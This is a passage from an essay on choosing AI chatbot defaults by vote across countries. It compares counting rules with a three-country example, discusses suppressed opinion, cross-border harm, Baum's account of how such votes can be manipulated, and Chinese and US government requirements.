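In the example, the margins are 33 − 27 = 6, 20 − 5 = 15 and 12 − 3 = 9. If these are typical, the large country should have the smallest weight because it is so evenly divided. The restrictive default then wins by 24 to 6. The difference of 18 equals the difference between 59 and 41 in the pooled vote, because adding up the margins is the same as counting everyone. The weights are a way to estimate a pooled vote when one knows only each country's verdict.

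#### Two European compromises

For most decisions, the Council of the European Union, in which national governments vote, requires a double majority. At least 55% of the member countries must agree, and they must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither default meets both conditions in the example. The permissive one has a third of the countries and 60% of the people, and the restrictive one has two-thirds of the countries and 40% of the people. Whichever default was already in place would stay. (The Council also prevents fewer than four countries from blocking a proposal on population alone, a safeguard that has no sensible equivalent with three countries.)

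In the European Parliament, larger countries have more seats but fewer per inhabitant. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6, a ratio of 16 to 1, though Germany has roughly 150 times as many people. A ten-member panel on this principle might give the three countries five, three and two seats. Suppose each country divided its seats between the two views in proportion to their support, rounded to whole seats. The permissive side would then lose six to four, with three members from the large country, one from the medium country and none from the small one.

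| Way of counting | Permissive | Restrictive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled vote | 41 | 59 | Restrictive |
| Blocs weighted by population | 60 | 40 | Permissive |
| One country, one vote | 1 | 2 | Restrictive |
| Square-root weights | 7.7 | 8.9 | Restrictive |
| Weights by typical margin | 6 | 24 | Restrictive |
| Double majority | 1 country, 60% of people | 2 countries, 40% of people | Neither |
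| Sliding scale, ten seats | 4 | 6 | Restrictive |

The EU needs elaborate voting weights mainly because governments cast the votes in the Council. An AI company can ask individuals, so it can usually pool their votes and avoid such weights. A sliding scale still makes sense for a panel that drafts the options, because a small country needs at least one or two members who would notice if a draft would offend or confuse people there.

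### Governments that suppress opinion

In any system where countries vote, some governments won't represent their citizens. A ruler who jails critics could cast 60 people's votes for a default that only 20 of them want. Surveying people directly bypasses the ruler, but they may be afraid to answer honestly.

Researchers have a partial solution called a list experiment. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "chatbots should discuss the government's failures." If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about half of the people agree with the sensitive statement, and the interviewer doesn't know which ones do. The method needs large samples, and it doesn't help if the government bans the survey.

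An honest survey can't recover the opinions people would have formed with a free press. If censorship has persuaded most people that a minority is dangerous, the survey will accurately record that belief. A company could leave the country out of the count, but this would punish its citizens for having a bad government. I think it would be better to count them and set limits that no vote can override, since the limits protect the minority whatever the cause of the hostility.

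Local defaults make this problem worse in one respect. In a pooled vote, people in freer countries can outvote a view that a government has imposed on its own citizens. A local vote removes that protection and leaves minorities without their allies abroad. A gay teenager in a country where most people condemn homosexuality would have much more to fear from a local default than the 27 people who lose when the large country sets its own.

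### Harm across borders

Oates's other condition was that one area's choice doesn't affect people elsewhere. The brief note on assisted dying meets this condition fairly well. A default on how readily the chatbot writes thousands of political messages fails it, because people in the large country could use a permissive default to flood the small country with messages during an election. A default on help with online fraud fails it too. On such questions the people at risk should have a say wherever they live, which favors one default for everybody or a limit.

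Users can also get around local defaults by using software that makes them appear to be in another country. If this is easy, anyone determined to misuse the chatbot can get the most permissive country's default. The workaround hardly matters for a moral note, which users can already remove by asking.

People may also claim that just knowing what a chatbot says abroad harms them. Citizens of the medium country might be distressed that families elsewhere hear no objection to assisted dying. If that distress counted as harm, almost no question would be local, because someone abroad disapproves of almost everything. Oates's argument is therefore useful only if harm means something more concrete than disapproval. But people who think that assisted dying kills the vulnerable will say that the harm they object to is concrete.

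### Users or citizens

A company would find it easiest to consult its own users, but their preferences may differ from the population's. Suppose 55 of the hundred people use the chatbot. Of these users, 28 of the 40 in the large country want the permissive default, as do 4 of the 10 in the medium country and 2 of the 5 in the small country. The permissive default wins by 34 to 21 among users but still loses by 59 to 41 among all hundred people.

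In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) describes two principles from democratic theory that are relevant to the choice. The all-subjected principle holds that people subject to a decision should have a vote, while the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by it should have one. The first suggests consulting users, because they get the default answer. The second extends the vote to people such as the dying father, who may never have used a chatbot.

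For small matters such as the length of answers, users seem the right electorate. The more a default affects third parties, the stronger the case for including everyone else. Wightman and colleagues found that richer and better-educated people already agree more with the models. If such people are also more likely to use chatbots, a vote among users would pull defaults further towards their views.

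### Manipulating the count

Each way of counting in the table has a respectable defence, which makes the choice easy to abuse. Baum points out that designers could work out which of the ethically defensible options would deliver the result they want, then claim to have chosen it on principle. A company that preferred the permissive default could argue that larger countries deserve more weight, or that users are the proper electorate, and it would sound sincere in either case. Baum warns that AI designers could use a biased vote to look legitimate, as authoritarian governments do with sham elections.

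Baum divides the opportunities for manipulation into three kinds. They concern standing (who counts), measurement (how one finds out what people value, which loaded survey questions can distort), and aggregation, which includes gerrymandering. In the three-country example, somebody could argue that the large country is really three regions of 20 people, each with 11 in favour of the permissive default. If each region and each of the other two countries had one vote, that default would now win by three to two. Redrawing borders cannot change the result of a pooled vote, which counts everyone together.

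Outsiders can also manipulate a vote. They might break into the system that collects the responses or persuade a member of staff to change the design. They can also change the population itself. In Baum's most extreme example, a government kills people whose values it opposes, and a system that follows everyone alive then follows the survivors. In a sense this has already happened, since the genocide of Indigenous peoples left their values with far less weight in any present-day count. If AI systems ever had votes, somebody could create new voters by copying software.

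Most of this is far removed from a vote about a moral note, and Baum says that systems built on aggregated values are so far mainly for research. A more ordinary risk is that an organisation campaigns to get its members to take part. If it persuaded 200 members to join a consultation with 1,000 self-selected participants, it could raise support for its position from 45% to 54% (from 450 of 1,000 to 650 of 1,200). Inviting people at random prevents this, because the organisation can't choose who receives an invitation. It can still try to persuade the public, and Baum doesn't want to prevent that. Baum's deliberately broad definition of manipulation includes education, argument and the campaign for women's suffrage, all of which Baum regards as good manipulations.

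A vote can't determine which kinds of manipulation are good or bad, because its result depends on which ones are allowed. Nor can it determine whose views count, since somebody must settle that before anyone can vote. Baum suggests using another ethical framework or combining the two, for instance by maximising people's wellbeing and letting them vote wherever the result would not reduce it much. Someone would still have to define wellbeing, and people disagree about whether assisted dying serves it. A more modest precaution is to publish the list of eligible voters, the questions and the counting rule before collecting any votes. This makes it harder to choose a rule for the sake of its result, though it doesn't make the rule correct.

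### What governments already require

Some governments set requirements for AI defaults by law, without consulting users. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or undermines national unity. Technical guidance from 2024, which has since become a national standard, sets two tests. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Without the second test, a provider could comply by refusing to discuss politics, history or religion at all.

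The United States has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to other customers, though a company might decide that maintaining separate versions for the government and the public isn't worth the trouble.

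The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid, a choice many Americans would call partisan. The Chinese rules don't aim at neutrality between political systems. It is hard to see how a single default on whether one-party rule is legitimate could satisfy both governments.

Companies that operate in many countries will therefore have some local defaults whether or not they hold votes. OpenAI's rule against changing the balance of facts from country to country has an exception for legal compliance, so a government can pass a law to get a change that OpenAI would otherwise refuse, unless the change crosses one of the company's fixed limits or the company leaves the market. OpenAI promises that when ChatGPT leaves something out of an answer for legal reasons, it will state what type of information is missing and why. If the woman lived in a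 country that banned information about assisted dying, she would at least learn that it had been left out and could look for it elsewhere.
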